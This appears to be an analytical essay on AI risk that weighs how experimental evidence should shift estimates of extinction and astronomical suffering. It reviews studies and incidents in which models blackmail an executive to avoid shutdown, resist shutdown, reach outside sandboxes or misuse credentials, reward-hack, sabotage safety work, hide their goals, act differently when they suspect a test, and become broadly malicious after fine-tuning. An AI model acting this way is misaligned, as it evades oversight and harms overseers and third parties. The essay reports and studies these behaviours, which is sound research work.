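Blocking one exploit doesn't always stop a model from finding another. After Luo and colleagues repaired a task by blocking access to the solution in the project's history, a model found protected material elsewhere in one of seven new attempts, and they had to remove that copy too. METR warns that punishing models whenever a monitor catches them cheating may teach them to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A low rate of detected cheating could then mean either that a model has better goals or that it hides its cheating better.

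If the recent improvements are real, they should lower our estimates of both risks, just as the earlier findings raised them. Anyone who took a 73% rate of cheating as evidence that astronomical suffering was more likely should take the fall to 11% in the next model as evidence that it is less likely. A partial fix has a less clear effect on the risk of suffering, because it could produce a near miss if the AI's goal involves minds.

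## What demonstrations of power-seeking show

The AI that steered its boat in circles had the wrong goal, but it could do no harm outside its game. A misaligned AI would need far more power to kill everyone, and most of the ways it might cause astronomical suffering also require such power. The usual fear is that it would take over, gaining lasting control over the world against human wishes. Experiments in which models resist shutdown, blackmail people or escape containment are evidence about how likely a misaligned AI is to try to take over.

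### A step that both risks share

As before, *m* is the probability that advanced AI will be misaligned. Let *t* be the probability that it takes over if misaligned, so the probability of a takeover is *m* × *t*. Each risk also depends on what the AI does once it is in control.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the problem in a similar way. It argues that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice, and separately that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. The company is evidently more confident in the first claim than in the second.

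Suppose, with invented numbers, that *m* is 0.4 and *t* is 0.2. Everyone dies in half of takeovers, and one takeover in a hundred leads to astronomical suffering. Without a takeover, the chance of astronomical suffering is one in a thousand, because of what people do with AI that obeys them. Now suppose a finding doubles *t*.

| Outcome | Before | After | Update factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction after a takeover | 0.04 | 0.08 | 2.00 |
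| Suffering after a takeover | 0.0008 | 0.0016 | 2.00 |
| Suffering without a takeover | 0.00092 | 0.00084 | 0.91 |
| All astronomical suffering | 0.00172 | 0.00244 | 1.42 |

The same update formula applies, with takeover in place of misalignment. The probabilities of extinction and takeover-driven suffering double together. Suffering under human control becomes slightly less likely, because humans are less likely to stay in control. How much the total risk of suffering rises depends on how much of it we originally expected to come from takeovers.

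### Why most goals might favor staying on

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis was an informal argument that agents with very different goals would all benefit from staying on and gathering resources. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a formal version of part of it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation, and an optimal policy earns the most reward.

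A hypothetical robot must choose between two doors. One leads to a switch that turns it off for good, and the other to a corridor with a library, a garden and a workshop, where the robot will spend the rest of its time in whichever it chooses. If each of the four endings has a random reward, the robot should choose to be off only if that ending has the highest reward, which has a one in four chance. With 99 rooms off the corridor, the chance is one in a hundred.

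The pattern doesn't depend on drawing the rewards at random. For any set of rewards on which being off is best, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the library makes the library best. The same swap works for the garden and the workshop, so every set of rewards that favors shutdown has three variants that favor staying on. The theorem extends this kind of counting to a large class of environments, for agents that care enough about the distant future.

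It isn't true by definition that good policies seek power. The paper measures power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible rewards. Suppose one road leads to a junction from which a robot can reach three destinations, while a shortcut leads straight to two of them. If each destination has a random reward between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3, so the junction offers more power. But a robot in a slight hurry goes to the junction only if the third destination has the highest reward, so most goals favor the shortcut. An example in the paper's appendix has the same values and the same mismatch between the action that gains more power and the one that more goals favor.

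The theorem counts goals but doesn't show which ones training produces. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to close this gap in 2023 by assuming that training rules out every goal that would have done badly during training and leaves all the others equally likely. Under this assumption, an agent that encounters a shutdown option for the first time will probably avoid shutdown, because the swapping trick works on all the remaining goals.

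Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds that assumption implausible. A model that has learned not to steal in familiar situations doesn't reconsider whether to steal each time it encounters unfamiliar goods. The experiments on goal misgeneralization support this view. When the coin was moved, the CoinRun agent kept doing what it had learned rather than picking a goal at random. But it also ran past the coin, so training that carries over to new situations is reassuring only if the right part carries over.

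Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem shows, on six assumptions and without counting goals, that an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably stop people from pressing its off button. One assumption is that the agent may care about the effects of interfering with the button but not about the interference itself. Thorstad replies that the agent's attitude changes once people ask it to shut down. The request is a sign that they have seen a danger, and an agent that gives any weight to their wishes will care about defying them.

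Thorstad makes a similar objection to the informal argument. Staying on may help an AI achieve one goal, but it may have many goals, possibly including respect for people. An existential catastrophe would require an AI that resists shutdown even when continuing to run would be catastrophic, and a catastrophe would frustrate many goals.

These objections work against the claim that the theorems prove AI will be dangerous. They are less reassuring if we already assume the AI is misaligned, because such an AI might not give weight to what people want. Thorstad replies that failing to do everything people want is far from ignoring an emphatic warning of disaster, just as a disobedient dog is unlikely to eat its owner.

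If Thorstad is right, *t* may differ between kinds of misaligned AI. An AI with goals unrelated to ours has no reason to hold back when people object. A near miss cares about people in a distorted way, so it might back down, or it might be certain that it knows better. If near misses usually back down, general evidence of power-seeking applies less to them, and they are the systems most likely to cause suffering. None of the experiments described below compares these two kinds of AI.

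J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a more mixed conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), which uses decision theory to work out which choices an AI with randomly chosen desires would lean toward. Such an AI would lean toward choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, and give it more choices later. But Gallow finds no general bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic.

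### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known version of the argument from power-seeking in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and Carlsmith gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for them (65%).
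2. People have strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways (65%).
5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power (40%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

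Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization are mainly evidence for the third premise, while blackmail and resistance to shutdown are mainly evidence for the fourth. The fifth depends on what AI can do and how quickly people notice and respond as much as on what AI tries to do. The fourth and fifth premises together correspond to *t*, which is 26% using Carlsmith's estimates.

If a set of experiments raised the probability of the fourth premise from 65% to 80%, the total would rise from about 5.1% to 6.3%. If the premise were certain, the total would be 7.9%. So anyone who already thought misaligned AI was likely to seek power should multiply their estimate of either risk by at most about 1.5 after a new demonstration, unless it also bears on the other premises.

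Like Hadshar's chain, the argument leaves open whether people die, suffer or live on under a fairly mild AI. Evidence for the fourth premise supports all three outcomes.

### Blackmail, shutdown and escape

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, tested how models behave when an employer's plans conflict with their goals or threaten to replace them. Each model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. The models behaved well when the researchers gave them no conflicting goal and no threat of replacement, so the blackmail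 depended on the situation.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, ran a simpler test in which thirteen models had to solve a series of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to keep answering problems anyway. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%.

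Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when they explained to the models how to comply. It also disappeared when they said they were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a better one. If the models had been trying to survive, this should have made them resist harder. Much of the original resistance therefore looks like uncertainty about whether the user cared more about finishing the problems or shutting the model down.

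Thorstad adds that nobody stood to be harmed in this experiment, that it is one study of one task, and that most of the resistance to shutdown came from Grok 4. The last point is true only of the runs in which models were explicitly told to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, three models from two companies resisted nearly every time, which matters if people forget to give it.

More recent tests concern sandboxes, the closed environments that limit which files and networks an AI can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new models before release. Researchers give the model a routine task in a sandbox they have deliberately weakened, and something outside the sandbox would help the model finish. The test has more than 1,700 scenarios, according to a Chinese-language news report, *Anthropic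 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The tasks may mention urgency or ask the model to search for something, but they never tell or permit it to leave the sandbox.

Reaching outside the sandbox is much more common than misusing what is there, so the results are easy to mix up. Recent Claude models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that models used files or credentials from outside at rates of 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. Some of that use was reasonable in context. According to 杨, Mythos 5 used such files or credentials without reasonable authorization in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models in 0.6% to 1.6%.

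As with shutdown, clear instructions helped a lot. Describing the sandbox and its rules, and telling the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%.

Some of the evidence comes from tests that weren't designed to tempt the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, as they usually did at the time, and the model ran without its normal cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, its actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

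Anthropic has also found four cases of Claude models getting into other organizations' real systems during tests, all in its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts that found no others as serious. In most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to do this, so four in 481 million is not a sound estimate of the chance of such behavior. At AISI, where the model did have the opportunity, the rate was about one in five.

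The search also has some bearing on Carlsmith's fifth premise. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first review missed it, and the company found it only in August. If a developer can take seven months to notice that its model has broken into someone's computers, it may not catch a more careful system in time.

### What blackmail says about suffering

Blackmail is a threat to cause harm unless someone gives in, and such threats are one of the main routes to agential s-risks. An AI that threatens to expose one man might also threaten a rival with the torture of simulated people. The blackmail study could therefore be evidence about both whether an AI takes over and what it does afterwards. If it is, it should raise the risk of astronomical suffering by a larger factor than the risk of extinction. For example, if the study raised *t* from 0.2 to 0.3 and the chance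 of astronomical suffering after a takeover from 1% to 1.2%, extinction would become 1.5 times as likely and takeover-driven suffering 1.8 times as likely.

I doubt that the study justifies even an increase that small. The models threatened to reveal the affair because it was the only leverage in the emails, and they gained nothing from the executive's distress except his cooperation. An AI that had taken over would not need to blackmail people who could no longer stop it, so threats would matter mainly between powerful agents. Large-scale suffering would come from an AI carrying out threats that had failed, but the experiment ended at the threat, so it does not show how often a model would do that.

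In another of Lynch and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the executive was in mortal danger, and many models canceled the emergency alert that would have saved him. This behavior is much closer to the standard story of extinction, in which an AI kills people because they are in its way, than to any story of astronomical suffering.

### Contrived scenarios and role-play

Critics say that these experiments show how models respond to an odd story, and that researchers then describe the response as if it revealed a motive. In the scenario, which is unlike ordinary office work, the model finds emails about its shutdown at five o'clock and an executive's secret affair, and has hardly any way to avoid the shutdown except blackmail. Language models are trained on a great many stories, and a secret that appears early in a story usually matters by the end. Perhaps the model blackmails the executive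 because that is the obvious way to continue the story.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, for instance, seemed to sign in sentences until his trainer, Herbert Terrace, studied the videotapes and saw that Nim was largely copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

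The comparison fits the shutdown results well, because an apparent survival instinct mostly disappeared when a second team of researchers gave clearer instructions. It fits the sandbox test less well, because that test covers many scenarios, counts outcomes, and distinguishes reaching outside the sandbox from misusing what is inside it.

A contrived test can show that a behavior is possible, though not how often it will occur. This matters because a chance to take over would also be unusual, and nobody can test it directly. But these tests usually rule out harmless options, while a real system would have many of those, as well as subtler harmful ones. The 96% rate is therefore not an estimate of *t* or of any similar quantity.

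A model that is only playing a role still does real damage if it is connected to real tools. In the four incidents in Anthropic's records, the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The role-play also makes these incidents weaker evidence of power-seeking, because the models' assigned task was to break into computers. A model that attacks a company it takes to be imaginary may be careless about the evidence in front of it without seeking power over the company.

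The AISI runs are harder to explain in this way, because the testers had deliberately turned on internet access. Summerfield and colleagues wrote their sceptical warning at AISI, and a year later the institute reported an incident of its own. Their advice about method is still good, but it is no longer an adequate reply to say that this only happens in invented stories.

### Models that suspect a test

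A model that suspects it is being tested might behave worse than usual because it thinks nothing is at stake, or better because it expects to be watched. Lynch and colleagues found signs of better behavior. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. This comparison relies on what the model wrote, and the two groups of runs might have differed in other ways. Still, it counts against the idea that the blackmail came mainly from models that thought the scenario was fake.

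Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in AISI's tests. A model can consider this without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a narrower measure from Anthropic, based partly on the model's internal activity, of how often awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. By this measure, it did so in 43% of test conversations for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema criticizes Anthropic for not saying whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

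So we can't tell how much of the fall from 25.8% to about 1% in the sandbox test reflects better behavior outside tests. Anthropic thinks training models to respect boundaries may have helped, but hasn't fully established the cause.

Test awareness makes a good result less informative. Suppose that well-aligned models pass a test 95% of the time, and that misaligned ones pass 30% of the time if they can't recognize it as a test and 90% if they can. If someone initially puts the chance of misalignment at 40%, a pass should lower their estimate to about 17% if a misaligned model couldn't recognize the test, but only to about 39% if it could. Bad results are still somewhat informative, since a model that misbehaves despite suspecting a test does so when it has the most reason to be careful.

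This asymmetry can be misused, though. If we count every failure as evidence of danger and every success as evidence of cunning, the experiments can only raise our estimate of *t*. A good result should lower that estimate a little if the test aroused the model's suspicion, and a lot if it did not.

### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, Hadshar reviewed the evidence for power-seeking and found it "concerning but inconclusive". That was fair at the time, when the case rested on theory and a few suggestive examples. In 2025, Anthropic still knew of no cases outside the laboratory like those in its blackmail study, according to text from its announcement included in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). By the autumn of 2026, models from two leading companies had gained access to real organizations' computers without permission. In the Hugging Face attack,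 OpenAI's models first broke out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

However, nobody has yet reported an AI system that gathered power and kept it for a purpose of its own. The models in the sandbox test took what would help with their current task. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found the model working around restrictions in fewer than one in ten thousand of the outputs checked, and it did so to complete the user's task. The findings include very little power-seeking that goes beyond the current task, which is the kind that matters for takeover.

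Taking unauthorized access for one task is still worrying, because it shows that a restriction doesn't always hold when a model has a use for what it blocks. A system working on a years-long project would have a use for many things that restrictions block. I think this should raise *t* somewhat compared with 2023, but by less than one might infer from the number of incidents. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who often criticizes Anthropic's risk assessments, tentatively agrees with the company that the risk from misalignment in its latest model is "low". That judgment concerns one current model, while *t* is about far more capable ones.

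Anyone convinced by the sceptics should apply their arguments to both risks. If the blackmail was role-play, it was not evidence that AI will take over, whether the result would be extinction or astronomical suffering. An argument that digital minds can't suffer is different, because it concerns what happens after a takeover and counts only against astronomical suffering.

The two risks need not fall by the same proportion, though. In the earlier example, undoing the finding would bring *t* back from 0.4 to 0.2, which would halve the risk of extinction but cut the total risk of astronomical suffering by only about 30%. Some of the suffering risk comes from futures in which people stay in control, and that part does not depend on whether models blackmail anyone.

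## Whether misaligned models are indifferent or malicious

A model that cancels an emergency alert because a man is in its way probably doesn't care whether he suffers. A model that wanted him to suffer would be misaligned in a different way, and far more dangerous to anyone who had to keep living under its control. Several experiments provide evidence about which kind of misaligned AI to expect. Their results can change estimates of the risk of astronomical suffering even if they don't change the estimated probability of misalignment.

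### Why malice matters more for suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that some misaligned AIs are much worse than others. If alignment fails, its researchers would prefer an AI that is indifferent to us over one that is malicious, for example sadistic or spiteful. Powerful people with these traits have caused a great deal of suffering, and an AI with the same traits and more power could produce a future far worse than one in which nobody exists.

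In the update formula, *a* is the probability of an outcome if AI is misaligned. If misaligned AI can be either indifferent or malicious, *a* is the average of the outcome's probability under each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. A finding that malice is more common than previously thought therefore changes *a*, even if *m* stays the same.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned and that 1% of misaligned AIs are malicious. The chance of astronomical suffering is 50% if the AI is malicious and 0.1% if it is indifferent. The chance of extinction is 30% if the AI is malicious, since it might keep people alive to hurt them, and 50% if it is indifferent. Now suppose a finding raises the share of misaligned AIs that are malicious to 5%.

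| | Malicious share 1% | Malicious share 5% | Update factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Astronomical suffering | 0.0012 | 0.0052 | 4.33 |
| Extinction | 0.0996 | 0.0980 | 0.98 |

The risk of suffering more than quadruples, while the risk of extinction barely changes. Even before the finding, malicious AI accounted for about five-sixths of the suffering risk, although only 1% of misaligned AIs were malicious. A finding that instead cut the malicious share from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the suffering risk by three quarters and leave the extinction risk at about 0.1.

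The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.5. If only one malicious AI in twenty caused astronomical suffering, the rise from 1% to 5% would multiply the suffering risk by 2.3.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that preventing malice would probably reduce the risks of both extinction and astronomical suffering. In the example, preventing malice would slightly increase the risk of extinction, because an indifferent AI replaces the malicious one. The Center's view makes sense if preventing malice sometimes produces an aligned AI rather than an indifferent one, or if a malicious AI is more likely than an indifferent one to seize power.

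### Why training might favor spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. It might want to harm everyone, those who have wronged it, or the members of a particular group. An AI that punished a rival only to discourage further attacks would not be spiteful.

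Spite can cause suffering directly, and it can also make conflicts more likely. Suppose an AI and its rival would each lose ten units of resources in a fight. If the AI doesn't care about its rival, it counts this as a loss of ten. If it is spiteful and values every unit the rival loses at half a unit of its own, it counts a net loss of only five, so it has less reason to settle peacefully.

Macé and colleagues suggest four ways in which training could produce spite:

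- An agent with a reputation for fighting even at a loss can get its way, because rivals give in. Wanting to hurt them makes the threat believable.
- If training keeps whichever agent in a group scores highest, lowering the others' scores works as well as raising your own.
- An AI that learns from human behavior may copy people who retaliate when they have nothing to gain by it.
- An agent may learn to punish in situations where punishment is useful and then do it where it isn't.

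The last of these could go badly wrong without anyone noticing. If an agent's punishments are so terrible that nobody provokes it during training, it never carries them out, so training never corrects their severity.

People rarely want to harm everyone, but almost every society has people who seek revenge, often in ways that make little sense as a deterrent. An AI that copied us would therefore be more likely to become vengeful than cruel to everyone. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide cites Bing's chatbot, which briefly threatened its users, as a possible example of such imitation.

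These arguments are mostly theoretical so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions experiments on whether training on zero-sum games makes a model spiteful, but the Center had not published the results. The programming tasks behind most of the known reward hacking have no opponent to hurt. Developers who do use competitive games could also easily remove some of the pressure toward spite by scoring each agent on its own performance instead of its rank.

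### Insecure code and malicious answers

The best-known experimental evidence about malice comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model some extra training. The training data was 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw, with no comment or warning.

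The model learned to write insecure code, doing so on more than 80% of new requests. It also started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user asked for three philosophical thoughts about AIs, a fine-tuned model answered that AI should enslave humans. It suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband, and told a bored user to try the expired drugs in the medicine cabinet. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated areas.

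To measure the effect, the researchers asked the models eight open-ended questions many times and had another model score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. The researchers selected the questions, so these rates don't measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

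Three comparisons help explain what went wrong. Models trained on similar but secure code stayed well behaved. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but didn't become broadly malicious. The most informative comparison used the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Those models didn't become broadly malicious either. Insecure code alone was evidently not enough, and Betley and colleagues suspect that the intention the code seems to reveal is the deciding factor.

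They got the same effect without code. They told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, and its answers often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences with the instruction removed, and it gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the number puzzles.

### Villains in the training data

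The leading explanation involves *personas*, bundles of traits that a language model has learned to express together, such as those of a helpful assistant or a villain. Developers train a model on text about many characters before they train it to act as an assistant. If it is later trained to write sabotaged code, it can learn to do so by adopting the persona of a character who would write such code.

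Owain Evans, one of the researchers on the insecure-code study, gave a version of this explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. He said that someone who is kind and honest about everything except Python code would be very strange and hardly appears in the text that models learn from, whereas people who are generally bad are much more common there.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model starts out treating the assistant as 999 times as likely to be helpful as malicious, and a malicious character is 50 times as likely as a helpful one to write flawed code without a warning. After two examples of such code, malice is about 2.5 times as likely as helpfulness, and after three it is about 125 times as likely. If the user has asked for flawed code, though, a helpful character would write it too, so the examples show very little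 about the assistant's character. The calculation matches the result of the third comparison, although training doesn't literally carry it out.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found something inside GPT-4o that behaves like such a persona. Their method had four steps:

1. They trained a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, many of which correspond to something a person can recognize.
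2. They compared the activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and picked out 1,000 features that had become more active.
3. They artificially strengthened these features in the original GPT-4o, to see which ones made it misbehave.
4. They kept the ten with the strongest effects and confirmed that weakening these made misaligned models behave better.

The most powerful feature is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". When they strengthened it, GPT-4o talked like a comically evil character. Most of the other nine features related to sarcasm, satire or fiction. In a related experiment, references to taking on a "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini after it had been rewarded in training for insecure code.

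The finding also holds for smaller models from other companies. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made them give misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Strengthening a single feature in one well-behaved model raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%, and adjusting features in misaligned models lowered the rate to about 1% in some of them. Adjusting random features had almost no effect.

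Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. So fine-tuning on stories about villains doesn't seem to be enough to make the assistant behave like one. The format of the examples, or something about model-written text, also matters.

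These results weaken the argument from random goals, one of the main reasons for thinking malice is extremely unlikely. That argument treats cruelty as one of countless possible goals, but a language model already has a representation of cruel characters, and a little training can make it act like one. In people, sadism also tends to occur with narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, as the Center on Long-Term Risk guide points out. If models have learned this pattern from human writing, training that encourages manipulation could also make them somewhat more sadistic.

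### Models that learn to cheat

Developers sometimes reward cheating by accident, though they don't set out to train their models on sabotaged code. In a 2025 Anthropic study that Evans discussed with Qureshi, a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then became misaligned more broadly. When a user asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that its real goal was to maximize reward, then answered that it wanted to be a helpful and harmless assistant. When researchers had it work on a real safety project, it tried to sabotage the work.

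In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this at AISI with models that anyone can download. They got the models to cheat consistently, but the broader misalignment varied a lot. One small model framed a colleague in 65% of runs of a test designed to tempt it, yet gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions only 2.5% of the time. A comparison model that could not cheat in training also became more misaligned, so cheating may not have caused all of the misalignment.

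Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar split when they trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. The model became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but it scored 0% on their main measure of malice. The toxic persona feature did become more active, so the training may have pushed the model slightly toward malice.

The larger experiment with Claude in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* points even more clearly toward indifference. The model broke into computers to get an answer key, but it behaved well when there was no obvious grader. It never made such attacks in the tests before it learned to cheat. Afterwards, it even tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building biological weapons. An AI that gives such advice to get a high score could cause millions of deaths without wanting anyone to suffer.

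Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers reward-seekers safer in many ways than an AI that secretly plans to take over the world. Each copy of a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its own current actions, so the copies have no shared goal, and many reward-seekers would settle for something that takes few resources to provide. The analysis warns that vastly superhuman reward-seekers would still pose an enormous risk of humans losing control.

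Cheating in training is probably the most realistic of these routes to misalignment, because it happens without anyone intending it. If it usually produces an AI that wants rewards, evidence about cheating should raise our estimate of the probability of misalignment but lower our estimate of the malicious share. If such evidence doubled the probability of misalignment from 0.2 to 0.4 and halved the malicious share from 1% to 0.5%, the risk of extinction in the earlier example would double, while the risk of astronomical suffering would rise by only about 17%.

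### Harmless facts and a reversed sign

Training can produce a malicious persona without any malicious examples. In another experiment that Evans described, researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts about someone's life, such as a love of Wagner or a favorite soup. Taken together, the facts fit only one famous person, Adolf Hitler. The model started calling itself Hitler, gave his mother's name, and talked about expanding Germany's territory, although the training data contained nothing about politics.

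This experiment is the most relevant to group-specific spite because its persona is a real person who organized mass murder, whereas the toxic persona resembles a cartoon villain. A developer is unlikely to assemble Hitler's favorite things by accident. Worryingly, though, a filter that checked each fact separately would have found nothing wrong. A person reading all the facts together might guess that they describe Hitler, but Evans pointed out that a model could recognize far more obscure figures. His team got a similar effect with US presidents, including some of the earliest.

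An AI can also aim for bad outcomes because of a simple mistake in its code. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide describes a 2019 case in which Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly. A bug reversed the objective, and the model produced as much of that text as it could. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model wrote fluent, sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

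This is a small, real example of the sign flip that near-miss theory describes. It shows that an ordinary programming error can reverse a well-defined objective and produce something coherent and very bad. The harm was slight because the model could only write text and the researchers could fix the bug and start again. We also can't infer much from one accident about how often developers would make the same mistake with a powerful AI, or fail to catch it.

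### Whether hostile answers reveal a wish to harm

To cause astronomical suffering, a malicious AI would have to keep wanting to for a very long time and make sensible plans to do it. The models in these experiments show little sign of that. Betley and colleagues call the behavior "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and accept that their tests may not predict practical harm. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave acceptable answers four times out of five. A system with a settled wish to hurt people would give harmful answers more consistently, and one hiding such a wish would be unlikely to recommend a hitman, as this model did.

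A model also gives up nothing by saying cruel things. A better test of spite would let it choose between, for example, five points each for itself and another player, or four for itself and none for the other. A model that reliably chose the second option, even when no one could retaliate or be deterred, would be giving up a point to harm the other player. Macé and colleagues say that researchers still need good tests of this kind, partly because reasonable and spiteful punishments can look the same.

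Not all of the hostile answers are about suffering. Vetter and colleagues found that most of the features that caused misalignment involved pursuing power and control and treating ethics as an obstacle. In one model, the three strongest features produced different behavior: fantasies of being worshipped, lectures on how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilization. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

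A power-seeking persona is evidence about both *t*, the chance that a misaligned AI takes over, and what the AI does afterwards, so it should raise the estimated risk of extinction too. Only the specifically cruel part of the behavior supports an update like the one in the example, where the estimated risk of astronomical suffering quadruples and that of extinction hardly changes.

Researchers also usually cause emergent misalignment on purpose, with large amounts of bad data. In Wang and colleagues' tests, broad misalignment appeared once about 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. Ordinary training data should contain much less bad data than that. This is only partly reassuring, because the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with just 5% bad data, while the model still passed every question. The cheating models also became deceptive without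 being trained on any examples that humans had designed to be evil.

### Retraining and inoculation prompting

A persona that is easy to bring out might be just as easy to suppress. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Almost all the misaligned answers disappeared. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.5%, even though the insecure code had nothing to do with health.

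*Inoculation prompting* is meant to prevent the problem during training. Developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, such as a request for insecure code, and leave it out when people use the model. Because the instruction explains the bad answers, the model can learn to produce them without taking on a worse character, much as in the experiment where a teacher asked for flawed code. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk review, Anthropic found that this prevents the broader misalignment that comes from reward hacking.

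The explanation apparently has to be part of the training task. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to get the same benefit by first training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with alignment. The model then practiced on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

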